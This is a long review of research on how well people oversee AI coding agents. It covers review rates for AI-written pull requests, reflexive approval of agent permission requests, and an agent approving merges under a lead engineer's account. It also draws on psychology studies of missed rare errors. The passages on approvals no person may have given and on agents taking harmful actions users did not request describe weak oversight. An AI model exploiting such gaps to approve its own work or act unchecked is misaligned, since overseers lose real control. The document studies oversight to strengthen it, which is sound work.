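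The first method is better for estimating how much AI-written code nobody has reviewed. The second is better for judging whether a typical team checks AI changes less often, and its results suggest that teams don't. But the second method is less precise. Its 95% interval for AI changes is 73% to 82%, so a gap of a few points remains possible.

Both comparisons leave out 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume and did not check whether they used AI, so the drop is evidence about bulk submission in general.

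The choice of projects also affects how neglected agent-written changes appear. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. But in projects that had both agent-written and human-written changes, people took part in reviewing similar shares of each, 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the human-written ones.

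Of the comments people left on agents' changes, 26% were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on human-written changes. Not all the other comments were careful criticism, because Duma and colleagues counted remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review. Some people may also have read a change closely without leaving a comment.

Researchers disagree about whether human review is increasing or declining. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written changes. They contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

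Some of the disagreement depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had given the agent the task. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agents' changes receive more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. The proofreading studies are a reason to count the developer as the author, since people who helped produce a text tend to read their own intentions into it.

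Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, but they reported largely the same range of checks for both. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code needed more correction.

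### More code for each reviewer

Even if teams review AI changes as often as other changes, they may review both less closely. Bodkin and colleagues measured how closely teams reviewed code by counting human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code. The last two rows of the table come from dividing the totals in their data.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, non-AI | June 2026, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
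| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate for non-AI changes and 36% for AI changes. Comments per change fell by only about a quarter for both kinds, so most of the drop per thousand lines comes from longer changes. The line counts include automatically generated files, so some of the extra lines may not have needed comments. Longer changes are still a concern, because developers in Baum and colleagues' experiment missed more defects in large changes than in a small one.

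*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a similar shift inside one company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

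People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but roughly doubled their number of approvals without a comment. People apparently had a fairly fixed amount of time for detailed review and spent little of it on the extra changes.

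This happened to changes of every kind. When He, Agarwal and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, the AI-labelled ones were about as likely as the others to receive a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. An engineer at this company would probably have had less time for every change, rather than singling out an agent's change for quick approval.

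Despite the thinner review, the share of reverts (pull requests that undo an earlier change) did not rise. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. Many defects never lead to a revert, and the changes labeled as AI may have been safer ones. Somebody also has to notice a fault before reverting the change. If the database plan's switch to the new server succeeded, the missing backup would never lead to a revert.

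### High approval rates and quick approvals

Records of how often people approve an agent's requests are even harder to interpret. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic suspects many users approve requests by reflex, though it published the figure to support replacing the requests with an automated check.

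An approval rate of 97% can result from either excellent or useless review. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of which are dangerous. A user who rejects all 10 dangerous requests and 20 safe ones approves 97%, and so does a user who rejects 30 requests at random and most likely catches none of the dangerous ones. Telling these users apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous. Anthropic knew this in an experiment in which paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

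Approval speed is similarly ambiguous. An engineer can take less than a second to correctly approve a command that only lists files, and a slow approval may mean only that the engineer was away from the desk.

Users treat plans very differently from single commands, and reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This is some evidence that people don't approve plans without careful review, as they may do with commands. But users can also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want something added, so the figure doesn't measure how many flawed plans they catch. An engineer might reject the database plan over the date of the switch, then approve a second version that still deletes the backup.

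Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports another Anthropic study, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users gave the agent more freedom. Experienced users may have learned when the agent is reliable or grown tired of checking.

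### Approvals that no person may have given

A recorded approval doesn't always mean that a person made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of work at Bashi AI, a financial software startup where Manji is the technical lead. From 3 October 2026, a change could be merged into the company's main code only if an account other than the author's had approved it and an automatic test had passed. Excluding routine updates by a bot, all 263 merges in the following two weeks met this rule, but for 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account.

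The 71 approvals do not prove that nobody looked at the changes. The agent was passing on Manji's decision in some cases, and Manji had left the decision to the agent in others. Nobody recorded which approvals were which, and GitHub logged them all as ordinary approvals by the technical lead. On 57 of the 71 changes, the code also showed signs that an agent had worked on it, so an agent may have both written and approved it.

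The conditions on an approval can also get lost. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that the team fix a misleading figure, but GitHub counted these as full approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use. This would show who approved a change, but not how carefully they read it.

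The company's two engineers said that review was useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or extreme values. One of them found a test that failed in three of five runs on their own machine, although the automatic check had passed. Both said that review added little when they only read the changed lines or confirmed what the automatic checks had already shown. Two people's opinions are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the experiment on silent defects, in which most failed attempts never produced evidence that could have exposed the fault.

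### The dispute over ending human code review

If people no longer have time to review everything, teams could stop requiring them to. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should take over routine review, with people stepping in when an agent is uncertain or a change is risky. On this view, requiring a person to approve large amounts of agent-written code makes the process look safe and slows everyone down. An agent can read the surrounding files, the history and the tests as well as the changed lines, and can run the program.

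The records support part of this argument. He, Agarwal and colleagues found that the number of changes grew faster than the number of reviewers, and that many approvals came without comment. The rate of reverts stayed flat, as one would expect if the human reviews that disappeared had caught little. Monperrus cites earlier research at Microsoft that found reviewers mostly improved style and maintainability and seldom caught deep logic faults.

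Anthropic reports data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm, so differences in the work or errors in the grading could explain some of the gap.

The evidence that agents can replace reviewers is weaker than the evidence that reviewers are overloaded. Monperrus presents no new data and relies partly on SWE-bench, a test in which leading agents resolve more than 80% of the problems. Somebody has already reported those problems, whereas a reviewer has to find faults that nobody has noticed. Monperrus also accepts that an agent may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, and proposes using several independent agents, which would help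 only to the extent that they miss different things.

Other researchers want to preserve human understanding even if it slows the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them, because people get less practice doing the work themselves. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. They recommend interfaces that deliberately slow people down at important points. They also recommend rotating reviewers and having them practice to maintain their skills.

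The strongest evidence for this side is probably a set of randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Because the experiments studied learning in people new to a library, they do not show that experienced engineers lose the ability to review systems they already know.

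Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly, through what they call comprehension audits. They designed these for companies developing the most advanced AI, where agents write much of the code. An audit would work as follows:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a new component, and study it before telling the team.
2. At short notice, the people responsible attend a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. They explain the design, how the code behaves and how it can fail, without help from AI.
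3. At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect. The auditors pass the work, pass it with conditions, or fail it.
4. A failure pauses the release of anything that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands it.

Auditing a sample could reveal a widespread problem. If a share *f* of all work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance.

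Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented case. A team builds a system that runs many versions of an AI model and promotes the best one. A person has reviewed every change, and all the tests pass. The team lead says the system leaves interrupted runs out of the ranking. When an auditor asks to see where the code does this, the team finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an interrupted run could win. The auditor's earlier, more general questions had not exposed the mistake.

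Nobody has piloted these audits, so nobody knows whether they would find such mistakes often enough to justify the experts' time. An engineer can also explain a system without finding its faults. For example, an engineer might describe steps 8 and 17 of the database plan well but never compare their dates unless the auditor asked what the restore depends on.

Agarwal and colleagues tried to explain why practitioners disagree by analysing a sample of 3,100 blog posts and forum threads about code review. They propose, as a theory to test, that AI can make review better or worse depending on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises the work. Their sources include many early adopters and companies selling AI tools.

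The two sides disagree more about routine code than about plans. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes and new designs, and argues that people should use design documents and dedicated reviews, rather than inspection of each change, to judge whether a system fits together. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Both positions call for human review of a plan to move a company's customer database, so an engineer would still have to find the conflict between steps 8 and 17.

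## Trials that change the reviewers: instructions, incentives, planted errors, expertise and numbers

A team that keeps human approval can try to improve its reviewers by changing their instructions, paying them, planting errors for them to find, choosing experts or adding a second reviewer. Researchers have tested all of these, mostly with trivia questions, short texts and pictures. A remedy is most useful if it raises sensitivity, which is reviewers' ability to tell flawed plans from sound ones. If it only shifts the criterion, which is how readily they object, the team could get the same result by telling reviewers to object more often.

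### Warnings and reading goals

Warnings did little to raise sensitivity in the experiments on wrong names and contradictory texts. In *Validation processes and reading purpose*, Van Moort, Koornneef and colleagues (2022) tested a different instruction. They told some students to memorise texts for a test the next day, and others just to read attentively. The 120 students read 40 short texts about well-known historical events, one sentence at a time. In some versions, a key sentence fitted badly with the preceding text. For example, one text described how fundraising for the Statue of Liberty had gone so badly that the project seemed doomed, and then stated that the statue had been delivered to the United States. In other versions, the key sentence was false.

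The students who expected a test spent 9% longer on the key sentences (2.72 seconds compared with 2.49). Both groups slowed down at sentences that were false or fitted badly, but the students who expected a test did not slow down reliably more. At false sentences, they slowed by 0.36 seconds and the other students by 0.29. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so a small effect remains possible. Expecting a test also improved memory for key sentences that fitted the text, but not for those that conflicted with it. An engineer who expects to have to explain a plan may likewise learn its coherent parts better without becoming more alert to its conflicts. This remains uncertain because nobody in the experiment had to report errors.

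### Judging accuracy and predicting the result

Giving readers a task to do with each statement may work better than giving them a goal. Van Moort and colleagues describe an experiment by Rapp and colleagues (2014) with stories that mixed true and false assertions. Some people read for comprehension, while others corrected or highlighted the false statements. When participants later judged whether claims were true, the false statements had less influence on those who had corrected or highlighted them.

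This should also apply to steps that conflict with something the reviewer knows, such as allowing ten minutes for a six-hour restore. It is less likely to help with the conflict between steps 8 and 17, since a reviewer could mark each step as correct.

A reviewer could instead predict the result before reading. For example, the engineer could write down which backups ought to exist on day three, then work out which ones the plan would leave. The evidence that this would help is indirect. In other experiments that van Moort and colleagues review, people read a description of a house as a burglar or a possible buyer would, and such instructions changed what readers attended to and remembered. A prediction might direct attention to the backups in the same way, but those experiments didn't measure whether readers found contradictions. Predicting would also help only with results the engineer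 thought to predict.

### Trust in the author

Teams sometimes hope that reviewers will read more critically if they distrust the agent. Wertgen and Richter (2020), in *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, give a reason for doubt. Their participants read short stories in which somebody stated a fact that was either plainly true or plainly false, such as "The sun is the biggest planet in the solar system." The story described the speaker as knowing either a lot about the subject or almost nothing. In the first experiment, 34 people rated how plausible the statements were, from 1 to 7:

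| Speaker | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot | 5.72 | 2.41 |
| Knows almost nothing | 5.00 | 2.72 |

Readers separated true statements from false ones more sharply when the speaker was an expert. When the speaker was ignorant, they had a lower opinion of true statements, which is comparable to a false alarm, and a slightly higher opinion of false ones. In the second experiment, 59 people took about 5% longer to read false statements when the speaker was an expert, as though the mismatch between speaker and statement had surprised them.

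Foy and colleagues (2017) found the opposite with claims that readers couldn't check. In one of their stories, a party guest says there are wolves in the yard. People read on more easily if the guest was sober than if the guest was on drugs. Wertgen and Richter suggest that a credible source makes an uncertain claim easier to accept and a plainly false one more jarring.

If they are right, an agent's good reputation would help reviewers notice a statement they know to be false, but would also make them more likely to accept uncertain statements. The assumption behind step 8, that nobody needs a backup more than a day old, is uncertain until the reviewer has read the rest of the plan. A general instruction to distrust the agent might make engineers question that assumption, but it would make them question the sound steps too.

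### Money

Engineers have more at stake than volunteers in a trivia experiment, which could make them more accurate. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested the effect of incentives in the last two of their four experiments, which involved 914 people in all. Students answered 20 distorted and 20 sound questions. Some received only a flat fee. Others also gained 15 or 30 cents for each correct answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one, so they could earn up to €12 extra. Answering "Don't know" cost nothing. The table shows the average number of each type of answer out of 20, with both experiments combined.

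| Stake per question | Distorted: missed the error | Distorted: "can't be answered" | Distorted: "don't know" | Sound: "can't be answered" | Sound: "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.92 | 8.75 | 1.75 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| 15 cents | 8.24 | 8.96 | 2.28 | 2.20 | 1.91 |
| 30 cents | 7.78 | 9.13 | 2.37 | 2.20 | 2.06 |

With the higher stake, people fell for the illusion on about one fewer question in 20, a relative drop of 13%. This improvement cost roughly €4 per person and was reliable in only one of the two experiments taken separately. More than half of it came from people choosing "don't know". They detected hardly any more errors and rejected no more sound questions, and d′ was about 1.1 with or without the money.

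Passing a plan to a colleague is the reviewer's equivalent of answering "don't know". This would be useful if reviewers passed on mainly the flawed plans, but the students' "don't know" answers increased almost as much on sound questions (by 0.44) as on distorted ones (by 0.62).

People tend to believe a statement more after seeing it several times, which psychologists call the truth effect. Speckmann (2022), in *Investigating Meaningful Consequences as an Attenuation Strategy for the Truth Effect*, reports that payment also did little, if anything, to weaken this effect, and proposes combining it with lessons in how to avoid such errors. Plans often repeat assurances, such as that the team can always go back to the old server. A bonus for accuracy probably wouldn't make reviewers more sceptical of them.

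Paying extra for rare finds may help more. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people searching pictures found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although a target's frequency still mattered more than its reward. A team that paid a bonus for each serious fault found would also have to discourage groundless objections, or reviewers could earn more by objecting to everything.

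### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found this in *Memory and the Moses illusion* by varying how many of their questions were distorted. Researchers usually exclude people who fail a later test of the fact, assuming they never knew it. Bottoms and colleagues point out that this probably makes the illusion look smaller than it is, since some of those people may have learned the wrong name from the experiment.

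Psychologists have measured the effect of rarity mainly in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a picture of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in a study by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Early studies attributed this to the criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people who see few targets make fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits, and decide sooner that nothing is there. Later eye tracking showed that they also look at fewer objects.

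Boredom may be part of the reason people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, a message asked whether they had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially when targets were rare. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of the target did little to improve their predictions of who would miss it.

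Dewis and colleagues still think rarity has some effect of its own. Their evidence for mind wandering as a cause is limited because they recorded it but didn't control it. Some people may have reported mind wandering because their last answer had felt like a guess. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, since shorter review sessions might help with inattention but would do less about a strict criterion.

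*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts to make people search more thoroughly. Making people wait before they could answer did not stop them from missing more targets when targets were rare, and neither did using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Filming people made them more accurate overall, but they still missed more of the rare targets. Making reviewers wait before they can click "approve" may therefore achieve little by itself.

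One change of instructions did remove the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item most like the target in every picture, instead of deciding whether a target was present. When there was a target, people often picked it. This would be useless at an airport, because people would also pick something from every harmless bag. When Gillies and Kosovicheva also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, people again missed more targets when targets were rare.

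The idea may suit plans better than luggage. Reviewers could be required to name the step most likely to make the plan fail, and someone could then test that step whatever the reviewer thought of it. Testing one step of each plan takes much less work than opening every bag. It would help with the database plan only if the reviewer named the restore or the clean-up. Reviewers would also be at a disadvantage, because people searching for a T knew what their target looked like.

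These picture searches take seconds, whereas an engineer may spend an hour on one plan. An engineer may also see too few plans to get used to their being sound. But each plan contains many sound steps for every bad one, and the trivia results show that rarity affects reading as well as visual search.

### Planted test items

Many airports try to counter the effect of rarity with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real bag. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, by Hofer and Schwaninger, explains that a message appears when the screener spots the planted item, fails to spot it in time, or raises an alarm when the machine planted nothing. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

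Becker and colleagues tested whether planted items also improve detection of real ones. In their fourth experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary pictures. In one block of trials, the researchers added 50 pictures that all contained a target, and the target was the same letter in four out of five of them. The table shows how many targets people found in the ordinary pictures. The shares in the second column are calculated from the design and include the planted pictures.

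| Target | Share of pictures containing it | Found |
|---|---|---|
| The letter planted often | 10% → 27.5% | 70.5% → 78.9% |
| The letter planted seldom | 10% → 12.5% | 66.9% → 69.9% (not reliable) |
| Both letters together | 20% → 40% | 68.7% → 74.4% |

Becker and colleagues infer that sensitivity rose because false alarms stayed below 2%. But false alarms were so rare that the researchers couldn't calculate d′, and a small shift in criterion would have been hard to detect. If people wrongly reported a target in 1% of the empty pictures, then in the standard model a criterion shift large enough to raise hits from 68.7% to 74.4% would raise false alarms only to about 1.6%. In an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, bursts of frequent targets with feedback did increase false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

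Eye tracking gives better evidence that people searched more effectively. In the third experiment, 32 people looked at about as many letters before giving up as they had without planted items (16.8 of 24, compared with 16.5), but they looked earlier at letters that resembled the one planted often. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. So at least part of the gain came from looking in better places rather than from being more willing to report a target.

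That also explains the method's main weakness. In another experiment, all the planted items were of one letter, and people got no better at finding the other letter. If a team planted only wrong file names, engineers might learn to check file names and still never compare the dates in steps 3, 8 and 14. The team would have to plant conflicts between distant steps, and vary them enough that engineers didn't just learn to look for deleted backups.

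Planted faults also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, note that some projected images look artificial, which could undermine the method. A fault inserted by hand into an agent's plan could also stand out, for instance because the surrounding steps still assume the original version. Faults from the agent's rejected plans might be more convincing.

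A team would also need to plant many faults. If 1 plan in 100 is flawed, raising the share to 20% takes about 24 extra flawed plans for every 100 real ones. Each takes up an engineer's time, and the software must ensure that nobody carries one out by mistake. It is unclear how few would be enough, since Becker and colleagues planted a target in a quarter of the pictures in the block.

A smaller number of planted conflicts would still let a team measure reviewers' performance, which ordinary review records can't do. If engineers caught 10 of 20 planted conflicts, the team could estimate their hit rate at 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 73%. The team would also need to record the engineers' objections to sound plans.

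The evidence from real workplaces is limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check how much it helps. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

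### Expertise

A team could also choose reviewers who know the subject better. Cantor and Marsh gave graduate students in biology and history questions from both fields, and the students had to watch for errors as they answered. One question was which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil in, when they were searching for gold. The students were less likely to miss errors in their own field, and less likely to repeat those errors later.

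Expertise did not eliminate the illusion, even when the wrong words were in bold and underlined. Cantor and Marsh conclude that even experts sometimes judge a statement by rules of thumb instead of retrieving what they know. Becker and colleagues cite studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners, like students, missed targets more often when they were rare.

How much expertise helps seems to depend on whether it matches the fault. Advanced programmers fixed more of an agent's silent defects than beginners, but experienced radiologists searching for lung nodules were no more likely than others to notice a breast tumour. For the database plan, the best reviewer is probably someone who has restored that system from a backup, because that person has a reason to ask where the backup will come from. An equally senior security specialist may have no reason to ask.

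However, some facts exist only in the plan, so even this expert, who knows the system, still has to find step 8 and work out the dates.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer adds less when some flaws are harder to find than others. If each reviewer catches half of all flaws and every flaw is equally hard to find, two reviewers together catch 75%. Suppose instead that half of the flaws are easy and half are hard, and that each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching an easy flaw and a 10% chance of catching a hard one. One reviewer still catches 50% on average. Two reviewers both miss an easy flaw 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and a hard one 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Together they catch 99% of the easy flaws and 19% of the hard ones, or 59% overall.

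| Reviewers | Easy flaws caught | Hard flaws caught | All flaws caught | If all flaws were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 59% | 75% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 27% | 64% | 88% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 65% | 83% | 99.9% |

The figures are invented, but the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment differed in difficulty almost as much.

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer independently objects to 10% of sound plans, and either can stop a plan, together they will stop 19% of sound plans. In the standard model, a single reviewer suspicious enough to object to 19% of sound plans would catch about 57% of the flaws in the example, almost as many as the pair. Adding a second reviewer is then hardly better than making one reviewer more suspicious. In practice, reviewers can discuss an objection and drop it if it proves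 groundless, so the extra false alarms may take some time without stopping many good plans.

Experiments with two searchers have given mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues had pairs search the same pictures together, which did not improve detection of rare targets. According to Becker and colleagues, a study by Kunar and colleagues found that having two people search did reduce the effect of rarity. People who work together can influence each other, which would make their misses more alike than the calculation assumes. An engineer who sees that a respected colleague has already approved the plan may read it less carefully. A team can avoid this by hiding each reviewer's decision until both have finished.

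Hiding decisions does not make hard flaws easier to catch, though. To catch more of them, the reviewers need different strengths or different tasks. Suppose the second reviewer catches 90% of the flaws that the first finds hard, but only 10% of those the first finds easy. Each still catches 50% alone, but the chance that both miss a given flaw is now 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, so together they catch 91%.

Few real pairs of reviewers will complement each other this well, but a team can get closer by dividing the work. For the database plan, one engineer could check each step against the documentation while the other ignored the wording and listed which backups would exist at the end of each day. The second engineer might miss a wrong account name, but would notice that the backup from step 3 was missing from the list for day three.

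## Trials that change how the work is presented: type, order, checklists and comparison

A team can also keep the same reviewers and change how the plan is presented. The options range from a different typeface to a table of what each step needs and changes.

### Type and spelling

Text that is easy to read feels familiar, and people tend to trust what feels familiar. Song and Schwarz therefore expected people to fall for the Moses illusion less often if the question was hard to read. For *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (2008), they gave 32 students one valid question and one about Moses and the ark. Some students read both questions in black Arial, and others read them in a grey brush-style typeface. They warned all the students that some questions might have no correct answer.

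Hard-to-read type cut the share of students who answered "two" from 88% to 53%. The share who correctly answered the sound question, which asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks and chocolate, also fell from 88% to 53%. Nobody called that question faulty, but more students named the wrong country or said they didn't know. The type seems to have made them doubt their first answer whether or not it was right.

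Song and Schwarz got a similar result with a second question, about what swallowed Joshua (in the Bible it is Jonah). Allen, Kwon and colleagues repeated the Moses experiment online as a student project (*Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, 2024). But Meyer, Frederick and colleagues found almost no effect among people waiting for a firework display in Boston (*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, 2015). The last two columns of the table show how many people answered as if nothing were wrong.

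| Experiment | People | Warned about faulty questions | Ordinary type | Hard-to-read type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Schwarz, Moses | 32 | Yes | 88% | 53% |
| Song and Schwarz, Joshua | 60 | Yes | 47% | 23% |
| Allen and colleagues, Moses | 51 | Yes | 92% | 69% |
| Meyer and colleagues, Moses | 539 | No | 69% | 66% |

Hard-to-read type may help only people who already know to look for errors, as reviewers do. But the three positive results come from a total of 143 people, who each saw one faulty question, and the student project's result was barely statistically significant.

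Hard-to-read type has mostly failed to help in other tasks. An experiment with 40 Princeton students suggested that it helps people solve maths problems that have a tempting wrong answer. Meyer and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 people. The average score was 1.43 out of 3 with ordinary type and 1.42 with hard-to-read type. The original benefit came entirely from one of the three problems, on which the students with ordinary type did unusually badly. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in a register of replications, records that a large project in 2018 found no benefit for logical reasoning either. *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* cites an analysis of 25 articles that found no effect on how much people recall.

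*Demotivated, but still attentive* (Tietz, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether awkward type keeps readers' minds from wandering, which matters because people miss more rare targets when their minds wander. In the study, 151 people read a scientific article of about 2,800 words in Arial, grey Comic Sans or an ornate script. When interrupted at intervals, they said their minds had wandered 33%, 35% and 37% of the time, respectively. Neither these figures nor their comprehension scores differed reliably. Motivation fell from 4.3 out of 6 with Arial to 3.6 with the script, a serious drawback for an engineer with a long plan to read.

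Hsu and Kaiser (2025), in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, tested whether a typo or a missing word affects how well people detect an error of meaning. Their three studies suggest that such slips distract people from the error of meaning. They found no clear evidence that noticing a slip makes people read more deeply. An engineer who stops to correct "databse" in step 17 may therefore be less likely to notice that the step restores the wrong file. Running a spell checker before the review would remove that distraction.

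### Which part comes first

Reviewers tend to start at the top and may lose concentration before the end. Fregnan and colleagues found signs of this in 138 popular Java projects, where files that appeared later in a change received fewer comments. The pattern held after they accounted for the number of altered lines and for test files, which attract fewer comments and often come late in alphabetical order.

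They then asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files. The first and last files each contained one fault, and about half of the participants saw these two files in swapped positions. One fault was in a discount rule. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 got 10% off, but the code left out level 2. Of the people who saw this file first, 61% found the fault, compared with 36% of those who saw it last. The other fault doubled the shipping cost for British customers. People found it 52% of the time when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

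Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. But about three-quarters of them thought a fault's position had not affected whether they found it.

The effect is much harder to see in the history of real projects. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 changes that each altered several files. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next change to it was a bug fix, judging by words such as "fix" or "fail" in the programmers' notes. The share of files with a missed bug rose only from 56.7% for files in first place to 61.5% for files in thirtieth place. Even this small rise may have little to do with order, since only very large changes have a thirtieth file. The measure also probably counts many repairs unrelated to the earlier review, because it implies that reviewers missed a bug in more than half of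 all the files studied. File order also doesn't explain why the rate was over 60% for changes to two or three files but only 35% for changes to ten.

*Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers, and only 10.2% considered the usual alphabetical order the best arrangement. Almost two-thirds were worried or unsure about whether it made them miss bugs, and about as many wanted tools that group files by how they depend on each other or let reviewers choose the order. These are opinions about missed bugs, though, and participants in the experiment misjudged how position affected their own work.

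Changing the order in which reviewers read the work may mainly shift their attention from one part to another. Davila and Nunes describe an experiment in which some reviewers read the tests before the code. These reviewers found more faults in the tests than the others did, but the same proportion of faults in the code.

If a team has two reviewers, one could read the files in reverse order. Suppose the detection rates for the discount fault apply to both reviewers and their misses are independent. If both read the faulty file last, at least one of them will catch the fault 59% of the time. If they read in opposite directions, that rises to 75%. For a fault in the first file, however, reading in opposite directions lowers the detection rate from 85% to 75%. Opposite reading orders therefore spread the reviewers' attention more evenly without adding much to it.

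None of this shows that a new order helps people connect distant parts. Fregnan and colleagues made sure that their two faulty files were unrelated, so their study could not test this. An engineer who reads step 8 of the database plan first, with full attention, will still see a sensible way to save storage.

### Checklists and focused instructions

A checklist tells reviewers what to look for, so its effect is easy to confuse with the effect of a clear instruction. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) separated the two effects in *Less is More*. They asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security faults. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database query failed, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break.

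One group simply reviewed the code. A second was told to look for security problems. The other two were told the same and also given a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 general items, and the other's had seven items chosen to suit this code. Both checklists covered the two faults.

| Group | People | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 33 | 3% | 21% |
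| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The instruction helped a lot, and the checklists did not reliably add to its effect. These figures don't include groundless objections, so part of the improvement may come from developers being more suspicious. But suspicion alone would not lead a developer to name MD5, and several who had missed a fault without the instruction said they had been concentrating on something else, such as the code's structure.

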